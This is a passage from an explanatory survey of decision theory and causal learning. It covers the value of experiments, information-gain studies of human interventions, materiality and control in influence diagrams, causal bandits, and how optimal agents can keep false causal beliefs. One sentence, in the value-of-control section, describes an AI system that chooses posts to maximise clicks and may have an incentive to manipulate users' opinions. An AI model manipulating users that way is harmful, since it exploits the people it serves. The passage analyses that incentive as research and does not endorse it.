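Suppose the agent gives some model M a probability of 1. Every observation she thinks possible leaves that probability at 1, since no other model can gain from it. Her beliefs tomorrow will therefore be the same whatever she does today, and the formula reduces to

VAL(a, μ) = UTIL(a, μ) + δV(μ)

The second term is the same for every action, so she ranks actions by one-shot utility alone. She would not give up any of that utility to perform an experiment, however small the sacrifice or however much she cared about the future. The colonial governor likewise introduces the cobra bounty only for its one-shot utility, and it reveals his mistake by accident.

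The tribe whose members pray for the sunrise expects a utility of 9 on a day when they pray and 0 on a day when they don't. Halpern and colleagues put the value of praying at 9/(1 − δ) and the value of not praying at 0, which is right for a tribe that never prays again. By the recursion, skipping a single day is worth 9δ/(1 − δ), because the tribe can start praying again the next morning. This is 9 less than the value of praying, so the tribe expects a one-day test to lower its utility by 9 and expects to learn nothing from it.

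Certainty is enough to produce this lack of interest, but an uncertain agent can show it too. With δ = 0.9, a farmer who gives M1 a probability of 0.05 should not spray, despite knowing that spraying would settle the question.

### How people choose interventions

Psychologists have studied whether people choose interventions that help them discover causal structure. They usually measure how informative an intervention is by its expected information gain:

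EIG(a) = H(G) − Σ_y P(y | a) H(G | a, y)

Here G is the set of causal graphs under consideration, y is a possible result, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty as the average of log(1/P) over the graphs. Entropy is 0 when one graph is certain and 1 bit when two graphs are equally likely.

Information gain does not depend on what the information is for. For the farmer, spraying has an information gain of 0.88 bits whether a saved crop is worth 10 or nothing. Cheryl's first banana has a gain of 0.12 bits, although it cannot affect her next choice.

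Steyvers, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Inferring causal networks from observations and interventions*, gave participants three tasks. People could distinguish causal structures to some degree from observation alone, and did substantially better when they could intervene and see the effects. Steyvers and colleagues modelled people as choosing interventions to maximise expected information gain, and concluded that people can make rational causal inferences within reasonable processing limits.

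Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis (2014), in *Decisions to intervene on causal systems are adaptively selected*, pointed out that the best-fitting version of the model assumed participants considered only their favourite graph and simpler graphs contained in it. To avoid guessing which graphs people had in mind, Coenen and colleagues showed each participant exactly two.

In their first experiment, 105 people recruited online tested imaginary computer chips. Each chip had three components, and two wiring diagrams showed how the components might activate one another. Participants could switch on one component at a time and see which others came on. Each link worked 80% of the time, and no component came on by itself. Participants ran as many tests as they liked and then chose a diagram. They did this for 27 pairs of diagrams, and one randomly selected pair determined their bonus, which was $1 for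 a correct answer minus 10 cents for each test.

Coenen and colleagues compared information gain with a positive testing strategy. A person who follows this strategy tries to produce the effects that one of the diagrams predicts, without asking whether the other diagram predicts them too. The score of a component is the share of a diagram's links that lie downstream of it, using whichever diagram makes that share larger. Suppose the diagrams are A → B → C and A → C → B:

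| First component switched on | Positive testing score | Information gain | Expected bonus after one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.16 bits | 52 cents |
| B | 0.5 | 0.61 bits | 81 cents |

Switching on A is satisfying because it usually turns on everything, but this happens in both diagrams, so it does little to tell them apart. Switching on B can activate C only in the first diagram. Guessing without a test earns 50 cents on average, and testing A raises that by 2 cents, while testing B raises it by 31 cents.

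Participants had to weigh what a test could teach them against its price of 10 cents. If B fails to activate C, the second diagram has a probability of 5/6, and choosing it at once is worth 75 cents. Testing B again first is worth about 77 cents. Participants made 1.56 tests per chip on average and mostly decided after one.

Participants chose the correct diagram 87% of the time. Neither positive testing nor information gain alone could explain their first tests across all 27 pairs, but a weighted combination of the two could. Individuals ranged continuously between the two strategies, and those closer to information gain were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.44. Positive testing was only slightly less accurate here, since simulated learners who followed it got 85% right after one test, compared with 92% for information gain.

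A second experiment, with 122 people, varied how much accuracy people would lose by positive testing. Everyone began with 20 problems about four-component chips. For one group, positive testing would have led to only 62% accuracy after one test, against 91% for information gain. For the other group, the figures were 93% and 95%. Both groups then tested the same 20 three-component chips, and the first group's choices were closer to information gain. *Strategies to intervene on causal systems are adaptively selected* (Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis, 2015), the fuller version of the work, adds a third experiment in which time pressure pushed people back towards positive testing. People seem to weigh the better results of information gain against the effort of comparing what every diagram predicts, an effort that VAL leaves out.

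A task with two diagrams and one switch is easy. *Conservative Forgetful Scholars*, by Bramley, Lagnado and Speekenbrink, studies a harder one, in which people choose long sequences of interventions and can fix several variables at once. Fixing several variables is sometimes essential. For example, to find out whether A affects C directly as well as through B, one can switch A on while holding B off. If C still comes on more often than it would by itself, A has a direct effect.

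Bramley and colleagues compared three goals that participants might have had: increasing their expected score, increasing their probability of being completely correct, and gaining information. These goals can conflict. If each correct connection earns one point, for instance, a graph can have a high expected score even though it is unlikely to be completely correct. The successful participants behaved most as if they were maximising information, even though they were paid according to their score. They also forgot much of the earlier evidence and partly made up for it by staying close to their earlier conclusions.

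Even a person who is paid for points has a reason to seek information if she expects to do more tests, because a result that does not improve her score today may improve it when combined with tomorrow's result, as with Cheryl's two bananas. Information gain is also easier to calculate than VAL, which requires a plan for every possible future.

Most of this research concerns which variables affect which. As *Actively Learning to Learn Causal Relationships* points out, a learner may also be unsure how the causes combine. If a child tests two old batteries in a toy that needs two good ones, a failure shows only that at least one is dead. If the toy needed only one good battery, the same failure would show that both are dead.

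### When the informative action is not the rewarding one

Positive testing looks more sensible when people want good results as well as knowledge. *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions* suggests that someone testing a herbal headache remedy may look mostly at cases where a person takes the herb. Suppose that 80% of headaches go away with the herb in two models, and that without it 40% go away in one model and 80% in the other. Only skipping the herb can distinguish these models.

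But if the herb is free and harmless, taking it is optimal in both models, so finding out which is true has no value for someone who only wants to get rid of her headaches. If the herb is expensive, she has a reason to skip it a few times to find out. A choice that looks like bias in an experiment about learning may therefore be the right one for a patient.

Liquin and Gopnik, in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, used an approach-avoid task with a "learning trap", in which participants who pursued immediate rewards and avoided losses could be left with a false belief. Children explored more than adults and learned more as a result. In terms of VAL, a person explores more if she gives more weight to the future or is less sure of her current model. The study doesn't show which of these explains the age difference, and children may also explore for its own sake.

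People may also have preferences about the actions themselves. In *Motivated Reasoning in a Causal Explore-Exploit Task*, Caddick (2020) studied how prior preferences affect causal learning. Participants repeatedly chose policies, such as more or less funding for border security, to maximise an imaginary country's economic output. If a participant dislikes a policy for political reasons, her UTIL includes both that dislike and the output. Testing the policy then gives her a lower UTIL than it would without the dislike, so she may rationally learn less about it.

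How much exploration is worthwhile also depends on whether the options' rewards are linked. In Acuña and Schrater's experiments, described in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, participants explored when the rewards were probably unlinked and exploited more when they were probably linked. VAL would prescribe the same behavior, because a person who knows that two rewards are linked can learn about one option while collecting rewards from the other.

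## Which variables are worth setting and which are worth observing

An agent needs equations and probabilities to calculate the value of an experiment, but sometimes she knows only the causal graph, which shows which variables affect which. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) shows how to prove from the graph alone that certain observations would be useless to her. *Structural Causal Bandits* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2018) uses the graph to rule out some interventions.

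### Observing before a decision

An observation is material to a decision if hiding it would lower the expected utility the agent can achieve. The agent sees the observation before she acts, and influence diagrams represent this with an information link into the decision.

Suppose Cheryl can take a tablet K that reverses whether she gets a migraine H, and her utility is UTIL = −10H. Before deciding, she knows both her potassium level D and whether she has eaten a banana B. If she takes the tablet exactly when she is deficient, her probability of a migraine is 0.10. Without knowing D, she would have to rely on B, and the probability would be 0.18. D is therefore material, and observing it is worth 0.8 units of utility. Hiding B would not lower her expected utility, because B gives no further information about her migraine once she knows D.

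We can reach the conclusion about B without any numbers by using a test called d-separation. We look at every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A set of variables S blocks a path if either of these conditions holds:

- The path runs through a member of S, and the arrows there do not both point into it.
- The path contains a collider, meaning a variable that both neighbouring arrows point into, and neither the collider nor any of its effects is in S.

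An observation is immaterial if the decision and the other observations together block every path from it to utility, or if the decision cannot affect utility. In Cheryl's case, the path B ← D → H → UTIL is blocked at D, and B → K → H → UTIL is blocked at K. The remaining path, B → K ← D → H → UTIL, is open at the collider K but blocked at D. She can therefore ignore the banana and compare only 4 rules instead of 16.

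Because of colliders, an observation can matter only in combination with another. Suppose someone gets a utility of 1 for correctly calling a hidden coin, and she can observe a second coin and a light that shows whether the two coins match. Either observation alone leaves her expected utility at 0.5. With both she always wins, so each observation is material when she has the other.

Everitt and colleagues prove that, for a single decision, no test based on the graph alone can improve on this one. If an observation passes, at least one set of equations with that graph makes it material, but the actual equations may not. For example, if UTIL = B − 10H, the graph has an arrow from B to UTIL, so the test cannot exclude B. But B is still immaterial, because Cheryl gets the same pleasure from the banana whether or not she takes the tablet.

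An immaterial variable can also influence the best decision indirectly. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. Race affects which high school an applicant attended, and the school affects the grade through the quality of its education. If the model has the school as an input, adding race would not improve its predictions, but race still influences them through the school. Removing the school from the inputs ends that influence but makes race worth observing.

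### Several decisions

In 2000, Nilsson and Lauritzen extended the test to several decisions. Their method removes an information link that fails the test, then retests the remaining links, because losing one link can make another useless. The order of removal does not affect the final graph. In *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022), van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt prove that if a link from a chance variable survives, some set of equations makes that link material.

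Their proof requires the graph to be soluble, which means the decisions can be ordered so that the agent can find the best rule for each one without knowing which rules she followed for the earlier ones. This condition holds if the agent remembers everything she has seen and done. It fails if, for example, one person sees a coin and leaves a one-word note for a second person, who has to say whether it landed heads or tails. The second person can interpret the note only if she knows the first person's code.

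The proof also excludes links from earlier decisions, and the test can give the wrong answer for these links. If an agent's first decision does not depend on any observation, she can choose it in advance and plan the second around it, so remembering the first decision has no value, even if both decisions affect utility and the path from the first is open.

Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, study cases like the note, where seeing the earlier decision raises expected utility from 0.5 to 1. They start from the strongest existing test for such graphs, from Lee and Bareinboim's *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies* (2020). Part of that test requires three separation conditions. Carey and colleagues prove that the first is necessary, in the sense that if it fails throughout a graph that also passes the simpler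 tests, every observation in the graph can be material. They leave open whether the other conditions are necessary, so a better test may exist.

### The value of control

A variable has positive value of control if the agent could achieve higher expected utility by choosing that variable's equation as well as her decision. The new equation can use only the variable's existing causes. For a single decision, Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows positive value of control exactly when a directed path runs from the variable to utility after we remove the useless information links.

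Cheryl would obviously benefit from controlling H. The benefit of controlling B is less obvious, because we again assume that UTIL = −10H and that bananas do not affect migraines. If she knows her potassium level, the link from B to K is useless, and removing it leaves no path from B to UTIL. If she does not know it, the path B → K → H → UTIL remains. On 10% of days, she eats a banana without being deficient or skips one despite being deficient. If she could replace the equation for B with B = D, eating a banana would perfectly indicate a deficiency, and her probability of a migraine would fall from 0.18 to 0.10. Controlling a variable can therefore be valuable just because it makes an observation more informative.

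The definition of value of control ignores whether the agent could set the variable. In Halpern and colleagues' terms, it helps to identify interventions that would be worth adding to the set A of available actions. Everitt and colleagues have a separate test for whether the decision can influence a variable as a means to utility, which requires the variable to lie on a directed path from the decision to utility. In their example, an AI system chooses posts to maximise a user's clicks. The user's original opinions have value of control, but the system cannot change them. Her later opinions lie on a path from the posts to the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to manipulate them.

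### When setting every variable is a mistake

Lee and Bareinboim show that if some variables have unobserved common causes, an agent sometimes should not set every variable she can, even once she has found the best values.

Suppose the weather is equally likely to be cold or warm. An agent in a windowless room wants the heater on when it is cold and off when it is warm. Her utility is 1 if the heater is in the right state and 0 otherwise. A thermostat reads the weather correctly and controls the heater. A switch determines whether the thermostat works normally or in reverse, and each position is equally likely unless she sets it. She must choose her intervention without seeing the weather or the reading.

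| What the agent sets | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| The thermostat's reading | 0.5 |
| The heater | 0.5 |
| The reading, the switch and the heater | 0.5 |
| Only the switch, to normal | 1 |

Setting the heater removes its dependence on the weather, and the agent cannot restore it because she does not know the weather. Lee and Bareinboim have a simpler example, equivalent to a room without the switch, in which doing nothing gives an expected utility of 1 and every intervention gives 0.5. An agent who always sets every variable would never discover this, however often she repeated the experiment.

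To avoid the mistake without testing every combination, Lee and Bareinboim first define an intervention set as *minimal* if dropping any of its variables would change the expected utility in at least one model with the given graph. The set containing the reading and the heater is not minimal, because the reading makes no difference once the agent has set the heater. A minimal set is *possibly optimal* if, in some model with that graph, its best setting is strictly better than the best setting of any other minimal set.

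If utility shares no hidden common cause with any variable that affects it, the only possibly optimal set contains all its direct causes. Otherwise, one can find a possibly optimal set as follows:

1. Ignore variables that do not affect utility, and start a group that contains only utility.
2. Add every variable that shares a hidden cause with a member of the group, and everything those variables affect.
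3. Repeat the second step until the group stops growing. The direct causes that remain outside it form a possibly optimal set.

In the room, the weather is a hidden cause of both utility and the thermostat's reading, so the reading belongs in the group. The heater does too, because the reading affects it. Only the switch is outside the group, so the agent should consider setting just the switch.

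Repeating the procedure on the graphs that result from interventions gives the other sets. After an intervention on the heater, for example, utility is alone in its group, and the heater is its only direct cause outside the group. Setting the heater is therefore also worth considering, and would be the best choice for an agent that liked warmth in any weather. Lee and Bareinboim prove that the procedure finds every possibly optimal set and no others. Of the 27 possible interventions in the room, only four are worth trying: two settings of the switch and two of the heater.

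They also simulated a problem with five variables to set, each with two values. A standard learning algorithm chose among four different lists of interventions:

| Interventions on the list | Number | Total reward lost after 10,000 trials | Probability of choosing the best one by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly optimal sets | 16 | 91 | 99% |
| Minimal sets | 75 | 472 | 97% |
| Every combination | 243 | 1,469 | 85% |
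| All five variables at once | 32 | 2,785 | 0% |

*Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) extends the idea to agents with several kinds of reward. It looks for sets of variables that might be Pareto-optimal, meaning no alternative improves one reward without reducing another.

### Choosing what to observe as well

If the agent in the room could look outside first, she could turn the heater on only when it was cold and get an expected utility of 1 without touching the switch. Lee and Bareinboim (2020) model choices like this one with mixed policies. A mixed policy has one rule for each variable the agent decides to set, and each rule can depend on variables she has observed. All other variables keep their usual equations.

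Even an agent who observes everything available may do worse by setting every variable it can. In one of Lee and Bareinboim's examples, C is a fair coin that the agent can see. Left alone, X₁ equals C 80% of the time. X₂ equals a second, hidden coin if X₁ = C, and the opposite value otherwise. Utility is 1 if C = 1 or X₂ matches the hidden coin, and 0 otherwise.

If the agent sets both X₁ and X₂ after seeing C, she can only guess the hidden coin, so her expected utility is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If she does nothing, she gets 0 only when C = 0 and X₁ is wrong, so her expected utility is 0.9. If she sets X₁ = C and leaves X₂ alone, X₂ always matches the hidden coin and she always gets 1.

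There are 15 ways to choose which variables to set and what each rule can depend on. Lee and Bareinboim show that, for this graph, only two are both free of redundant parts and possibly optimal: setting X₁ based on C, and setting X₂ based on C. Which variable is worth setting can also depend on what the agent can observe. *The Minimal Search Space for Conditional Causal Bandits* (2025) describes a case where intervening on one variable can beat intervening on another only if the agent can first observe a third.

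### Learning from feedback after each intervention

Materiality measures the value of information the agent has before she acts. Feedback after she acts has a different kind of value. If Cheryl learns her potassium level only after deciding about the tablet, she cannot use it to prevent that day's migraine, but it may teach her something about the equations. If she already knew the equations and how likely each context was, feedback would be worthless to her, but seeing D before deciding would still be valuable.

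*Causal Bandits* (Lattimore, Lattimore and Reid, 2016) studies the value of feedback. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions whose average rewards she does not know. In a causal bandit problem, the actions are interventions in a causal model, and after each one she sees the other variables as well as the reward. The paper assumes that she knows the graph. This resembles Halpern and colleagues' special case of an agent who is certain of the graph but unsure of the equations.

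In the main example, a farmer knows that only temperature, moisture and a soil nutrient affect her crop. Each season she can control at most one of them, and at the end she sees all three and the yield. If she controls none of them and the season happens to be hot and dry, the yield is evidence about the effects of both heating the field and keeping it dry. Observing a hot season is as informative here as creating one, because the three causes are independent.

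Lattimore and colleagues generalise this to N independent causes with two values each. Their algorithm spends half the trials watching without intervening, and the other half setting variables to values that it has rarely seen. They measure its performance by simple regret:

R_T = μ\* − E(μ_chosen)

Here μ\* is the expected reward of the best action, and μ_chosen is the expected reward of the action the agent selects after T trials. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the algorithm's regret is at most of order √(m/T), and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. An algorithm that ignores the graph and the extra observations has worst-case regret of at least order √(N/T).

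The number m measures how many values the agent will rarely see unless she intervenes. More precisely, it is the smallest number τ for which at most τ variables have a value with probability below 1/τ. If there are 50 variables and both values of each are equally likely, m is 2. The bound is then a fifth of the bound for an algorithm that ignores the graph, which is equivalent to needing about 1/25 as many trials. If every variable is always 0 unless someone sets it to 1, m is 50 and the advantage disappears, because the agent can't learn the effect of setting a variable to 1 by watching.

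An intervention can also reveal the effects of other interventions. Suppose each variable in a chain copies the one before it, the last one affects the reward, and the first is 0 unless someone sets it. Setting the first to 1 makes them all 1, so the agent learns what would happen to the reward if it set any one of them to 1. Lattimore and colleagues' second algorithm uses such connections in any known graph, but the agent must already know how each action affects the direct causes of the reward, so that only the reward's own equation is uncertain.

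Simple regret excludes rewards earned during the experiment. It suits a researcher who has a fixed number of trials and will then recommend one policy, but VAL also includes the utility that Halpern and colleagues' agent gets while she is learning. Cumulative regret, the total reward lost over all the trials, is closer to VAL, although it has no discounting and is usually calculated for the worst case instead of averaged over the agent's beliefs.

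### When the graph is unknown

Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash (2025) prove in *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* that it can be wasteful for an agent who does not know the graph to discover the direct causes of her reward before looking for their best values, even when there are no hidden variables.

Suppose a lamp is on only when someone pulls a lever or turns the lamp on directly. Pulling the lever earns the highest possible reward, but the agent doesn't know whether the reward depends on the lever or the lamp. She can't find out by pulling the lever, because that also turns on the lamp. If the reward depends on the lever, turning on the lamp alone would reveal this but earn nothing. She has no reason to try it, because pulling the lever is optimal in either case.

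Shahverdikondori and colleagues use a larger version of this example to prove a general trade-off. For some problems, if the probability of misidentifying the direct causes falls as fast as exp(−T^α), cumulative regret must grow at least as fast as T^α. When α = 1, the agent loses a fixed amount per trial on average, however long she continues. They expect the trade-off to be weaker if every variable sometimes takes each of its values by chance, because the agent then learns about the causes while taking the best action.

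Their alternative is to try a random sample of interventions that each set many variables. One of their simulations had eight variables with three values each. Only one variable directly caused the reward, and the agent could set three at a time. There are 1,512 ways to set exactly three, and one in eight of them gives the direct cause its best value, so a random sample of 40 has less than a 0.5% chance of including none of these. The agent can then compare the interventions in her sample without working out why some are better.

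Across 10,000 trials, practical versions of this method had about a twentieth as much cumulative regret as an algorithm that identified the direct causes first. One version also treated each result as evidence about every other intervention consistent with the values observed, much as Lattimore and colleagues' farmer does.

Shahverdikondori and colleagues also prove that knowing the graph among the variables other than the reward does not improve the worst-case rate. This is compatible with Lattimore and colleagues' result because the proof uses problems in which every variable keeps a single value unless someone sets it, and the advantage Lattimore and colleagues found disappears in those problems. To do better, an agent needs to know something about the probabilities as well as the arrows. For instance, Zhao and Zhou (2025) assume in *Causal Bandit Over Unknown Graphs* that the variables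 have normal distributions. Their algorithm combines passive observations with experimental results by adjusting for common causes, as in the calculation that gave Cheryl a migraine probability of 0.26. Its regret depends much less on the number of possible interventions than the regret of standard methods does.

Not knowing the graph hurts an agent more when there are hidden common causes. In the room with the thermostat, an agent who sampled only interventions on all three variables would never try setting the switch alone. But she may not need the whole graph to avoid this. According to Shahverdikondori and colleagues, Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu showed in 2024 that discovering part of the graph is enough to identify the possibly optimal sets. Zhao and Zhou also extend their method and its guarantees to problems with hidden common causes.

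## When optimal actions leave false causal beliefs in place

An agent who always takes the action with the highest VAL can still be wrong about the causal model forever. She learns only from the actions she takes, and she chooses them using the beliefs she already has. Halpern and colleagues describe how learning can stop by defining a steady state, a pair (μ, a) of a belief and an action that meets two conditions:

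- Given μ, no available action has a higher VAL than a.
- In every context that can occur, the result of a in the true model M\* leaves the agent's current probabilities for the models unchanged.

VAL depends only on the current probabilities, so a is still optimal in the next period, and its result again leaves them unchanged. Neither condition requires μ to be correct. The true model matters only because it determines what the agent sees.

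### The ritual and the bounty

The tribe that prays for the sunrise is in a steady state. Its members are certain of a model in which the sun rises only if they pray, although it would rise without prayer. They expect a utility of 9 if they pray and 0 if they stop, which would fit a sunrise adding 10 and prayer subtracting 1. So they pray, the sun rises as both their model and the true one predict, and their beliefs stay the same.

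If the tribe overslept one morning, they would see a sunrise they could not explain with their model. They would then adopt the true model, stop praying and get 10 a day, which is also a steady state. The tribe's initial beliefs determine which of the two steady states it ends up in.

The colonial governor is just as certain of a false model. In the true model, the snake level is 1 − H + 2K, where H = 1 if local people hunt snakes and K = 1 if they breed them. A bounty sets both H and K to 1, but the governor's model leaves out breeding.

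He offers the bounty because he expects a utility of −1 with it and −2 without it, but he gets −5. His model cannot explain a snake level of 2, so he abandons it, adopts the true model and withdraws the bounty. He then gets the −2 he expects and is in a steady state with a correct belief.

Unlike the tribe, which is wrong about the action it avoids, the governor is wrong about the bounty he offers. If he had wrongly feared that a bounty would lead people to breed snakes, he would never have offered one and never discovered his mistake. When only one context is possible, an agent who sees her own utility cannot keep overrating the action she takes, but she can keep underrating the alternatives.

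The outcome also depends on what the agent observes. If the governor saw only that people were hunting, and not the snake level or his own utility, both models would predict what he saw, so he would keep the bounty.

### When there is only one possible context

Halpern and colleagues prove two results for this case. The first is that the action in a steady state also has the highest one-shot utility. Each model here predicts a single result for each action, so if the result of a changes nothing, every model the agent believes possible must have predicted it. She therefore knows in advance that a will teach her nothing. Let V(μ) be the highest VAL available to her. Since a is optimal,

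V(μ) = UTIL(a, μ) + δV(μ)

Now take any other action b. It may teach her something, but free information cannot lower her expected utility, so

UTIL(b, μ) + δV(μ) ≤ VAL(b, μ) ≤ V(μ)

Combining the two lines gives UTIL(b, μ) ≤ UTIL(a, μ), which is the result. The converse is false. For the farmer with the pest, not spraying has the higher one-shot utility, but with a discount factor of 0.9 it is not a steady state, because she should spray to find out whether it works.

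The second result is that an agent who always acts optimally will reach a steady state, as long as her conditional probability system includes the true model and she breaks ties consistently. Every change in her beliefs permanently eliminates at least one model. Since there are finitely many models and the true one is never eliminated, her beliefs must eventually stop changing.

With one context, repeating an action always gives the same result, so an agent's beliefs can change at most once for each available action. An agent with three actions can change her mind at most three times, even if she started with billions of models. She may still settle on a false model, as the tribe does on the first morning.

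### When results vary by chance

Both results fail when contexts are random. Halpern and colleagues point out that an agent may keep choosing an action with lower one-shot utility because she thinks it might be informative, when it never is.

For example, suppose a patient believes that exactly one of two drugs will help her and that each is equally likely to be the right one. In each period, the right drug is worth 2, the wrong one −20 and no drug 0. A test lowers her payoff by 1. She believes it has a 50% chance of identifying the right drug and is otherwise inconclusive. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, testing until she gets an answer is worth about 14.5, and trying a drug to find out whether it is the right one is worth 9, so she takes the test.

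Suppose that the test never works. Under both of her models, an inconclusive result has a probability of one half, so it leaves her odds even, and she takes the test again. In this steady state, she loses 1 every period, although she could do nothing and lose nothing. After 20 inconclusive tests, an onlooker would suspect the test, since such a run has a probability of about one in a million under either model. But Bayes' rule only compares the models she believes possible, and these two fit the evidence equally badly.

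A mistake like the governor's can also persist because of chance. If Cheryl is certain that bananas are harmless, no number of migraines will change her mind. When the rival model is true and her utility is B − 10H, she keeps eating bananas and averages −5.54, although refusing them would get her −1.22.

Convergence to a steady state can also fail. In a mild case, an agent keeps getting closer to the truth without reaching it, because each result raises her probability for the true model a little but never to 1. In other cases, an agent's behaviour never settles.

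### An agent who switches forever

In Halpern and colleagues' example with a random number from 0 to 99, the agent chooses r or l and sees only whether her utility is 1 or 0. She believes that one of the first two models in this table is true:

| Model | Chance that r pays 1 | Chance that l pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| M^r | 75% | 50% |
| M^l | 50% | 75% |
| The true model | 50% | 50% |

When she chooses r, a success multiplies her odds for M^r against M^l by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and a failure multiplies them by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Successes and failures are in fact equally common, and one of each multiplies the odds by 0.75. If she started with even odds and chose r twenty times, with ten successes and ten failures, her odds for M^r would fall to about 1 to 18.

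So she cannot choose r forever, because the evidence would make her nearly certain of M^l and she would switch to l. But the results of l count against M^l in the same way, so she eventually switches back. With probability 1, she switches infinitely often.

Her mistake doesn't lower her payoff here, because r and l are equally good. But suppose a third option always yielded 0.6. She would never take it, because the better of r and l always seems to her to have at least a 62.5% chance of yielding 1, and the third option would teach her nothing. She would therefore get 0.1 less per period on average than if she always took the third option.

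Her conditional probability system may even include the true model, with a current probability of zero. She would turn to it only after observing something that both of her current models rule out, but both allow successes and failures. If she could see the number, she would soon find her mistake. The number is between 25 and 49 in a quarter of periods, and her failure then rules out the model in which her choice was the better one. Eliminating both models would take her about eight periods on average.

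### Stopping before finding the truth

An agent can also stay wrong when she gives the true model a substantial probability. Suppose the farmer, who thinks there is a 30% chance that spraying saves her crop, has a discount factor of 0.3. Spraying this year is worth 1.8/0.7 − 2.8, or about −0.23, and not spraying is worth 0, so she never sprays. The unsprayed crop dies every year under either model, so she never learns whether spraying works, even if it would gain her 6 a year.

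A more patient farmer would experiment, but one failure might make her stop. Suppose that spraying saves the crop 80% of the time in one model and never in the other. Let δ = 0.9, with the same costs and starting probability as before. The farmer sprays once. If the crop survives, she knows that spraying works. If it dies, her probability that spraying works falls from 0.3 to about 0.08. She would need a probability of at least 0.11 to try again, so she stops for good. If spraying does work, she has a 20% chance of giving it up even though it is worth 4 a year on average.

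Economists have known about this problem since 1974, when Michael Rothschild studied a seller who does not know the demand for a product. According to *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, Rothschild showed that choosing prices is often like a two-action bandit problem. A seller who follows the optimal policy may settle on the wrong price and never learn that another one is better.

Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied the problem more generally. They found that, under general conditions, an agent's beliefs converge, but not necessarily to the truth, even when the agent follows an optimal policy.

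The switching agent's beliefs do not converge, even though she is certain that they will. The usual proof shows that beliefs converge with probability 1 *according to the agent's own prior*. As Esponda and Pouzo (2014) point out in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, this guarantees nothing about what actually happens if the prior excludes the truth, as the switching agent's does.

### Self-confirming beliefs

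*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines a related concept in game theory for several players who learn about one another. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to her beliefs, and her beliefs are correct about everything that happens when the players follow their strategies. She may still be wrong about what would happen if the players acted differently.

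If we treat nature as the other player, the tribe and the impatient farmer both fit this definition. The patient with the useless test does not, because she expects half her tests to be conclusive and none of them are, so she is wrong about the results of the action she takes every period. She is still in a steady state because Halpern and colleagues' second condition requires only that the results leave her beliefs unchanged, even if they don't occur as often as she expects.

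Some self-confirming errors survive only because people are impatient. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003) examines which ones would remain if people lived very long lives and cared almost as much about the future as about the present. Its main example is a law of Hammurabi's that required a man accused of a crime to leap into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house, but if he survived, the accuser was put to death and he took the accuser's house. The law seems to depend on the false belief that the guilty are more likely to drown. Why didn't the authorities instead tell people that lightning strikes criminals, which would have needed no judges or witnesses?

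The paper's answer is that people would soon find out that the belief about lightning is false. Young people who had been taught to fear it would not be certain, so they would commit a few crimes, discover that they were no more likely to be struck, and keep committing them. Under Hammurabi's law, young people who tried crime would be accused and punished, and would learn that crime leads to punishment. The false belief matters to potential accusers, who could test it only by accusing somebody innocent. They can accuse someone only after a crime, and crimes are rare, so what they learned would be of little use to them.

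With an annual discount factor of 0.9, the farmer should spray if the pest comes every year. But if it came only once every ten years, her discount factor from one pest to the next would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. This is just below the 0.36 at which spraying becomes worthwhile, so she would never try it.

In general, the paper shows that patient learners can keep false beliefs about events two or more steps away from what normally happens, but they discover errors that they could expose with a single deviation of their own. The tribe's members could expose their error by skipping one prayer. The error survives because Halpern and colleagues assume they are completely certain of their belief.

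Suppose instead that they gave the true model a small probability ε, and that a sunrise is worth 10 and a prayer costs 1. Skipping one prayer would lower their expected utility by 9 − 10ε that day, but if the true model is correct, they would gain 1 on every later day. The test is worthwhile if

ε > 9 / (10 + δ/(1 − δ))

At δ = 0.99 they need a probability of about 8%, and at δ = 0.999 less than 1%. Any positive probability is sufficient if they are patient enough.

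### The closest of several false models

Patience does not help the switching agent, since neither of her models is true and she already tries both actions. Esponda and Pouzo developed their theory for such cases. They measure how badly a model fits by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of a result and the probability the model gave it. Each action counts in proportion to how often the agent takes it:

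K(σ, M) = Σ_a σ(a) Σ_y P\*(y | a) log [P\*(y | a) / P_M(y | a)]

Here σ(a) is how often the agent takes action a, P\* is the true probability of result y, and P_M is its probability according to M. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, her strategy is optimal given her beliefs, and she gives weight only to models with the smallest K.

If the switching agent chooses r a fraction s of the time, K is about 0.144s for M^r and 0.144(1 − s) for M^l. She should choose l when s is above one half, because M^l then fits better, and r when s is below one half. The only Berk–Nash equilibrium is for her to choose each action half the time and give each model a probability of one half.

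Esponda and Pouzo add small random changes to the payoffs for technical reasons, and prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to an equilibrium of this kind. They do not prove that behaviour will converge, and the switching agent's behaviour does not.

Their example of a seller shows how a false model can make whichever choice an agent makes look worse than the alternative. The seller can charge 2 or 10, and will on average sell 34 units at the lower price and 2 at the higher one. She assumes that sales are a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values are a = 42 and b = 4, both outside the ranges she assumes.

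If she always charged 2, the line with a = 40 and b = 3 would fit her sales perfectly. But that line predicts sales of 10 at the higher price, for a revenue of 100 instead of 68, so she would raise the price. If she always charged 10, lines such as a = 37 and b = 3.5 would fit. That line predicts sales of 30 at the lower price, for a revenue of 60 instead of 20, so she would cut the price again. In the only equilibrium, she charges 10 once every 36 periods on average, and each time she earns 48 less than she would by charging 2.

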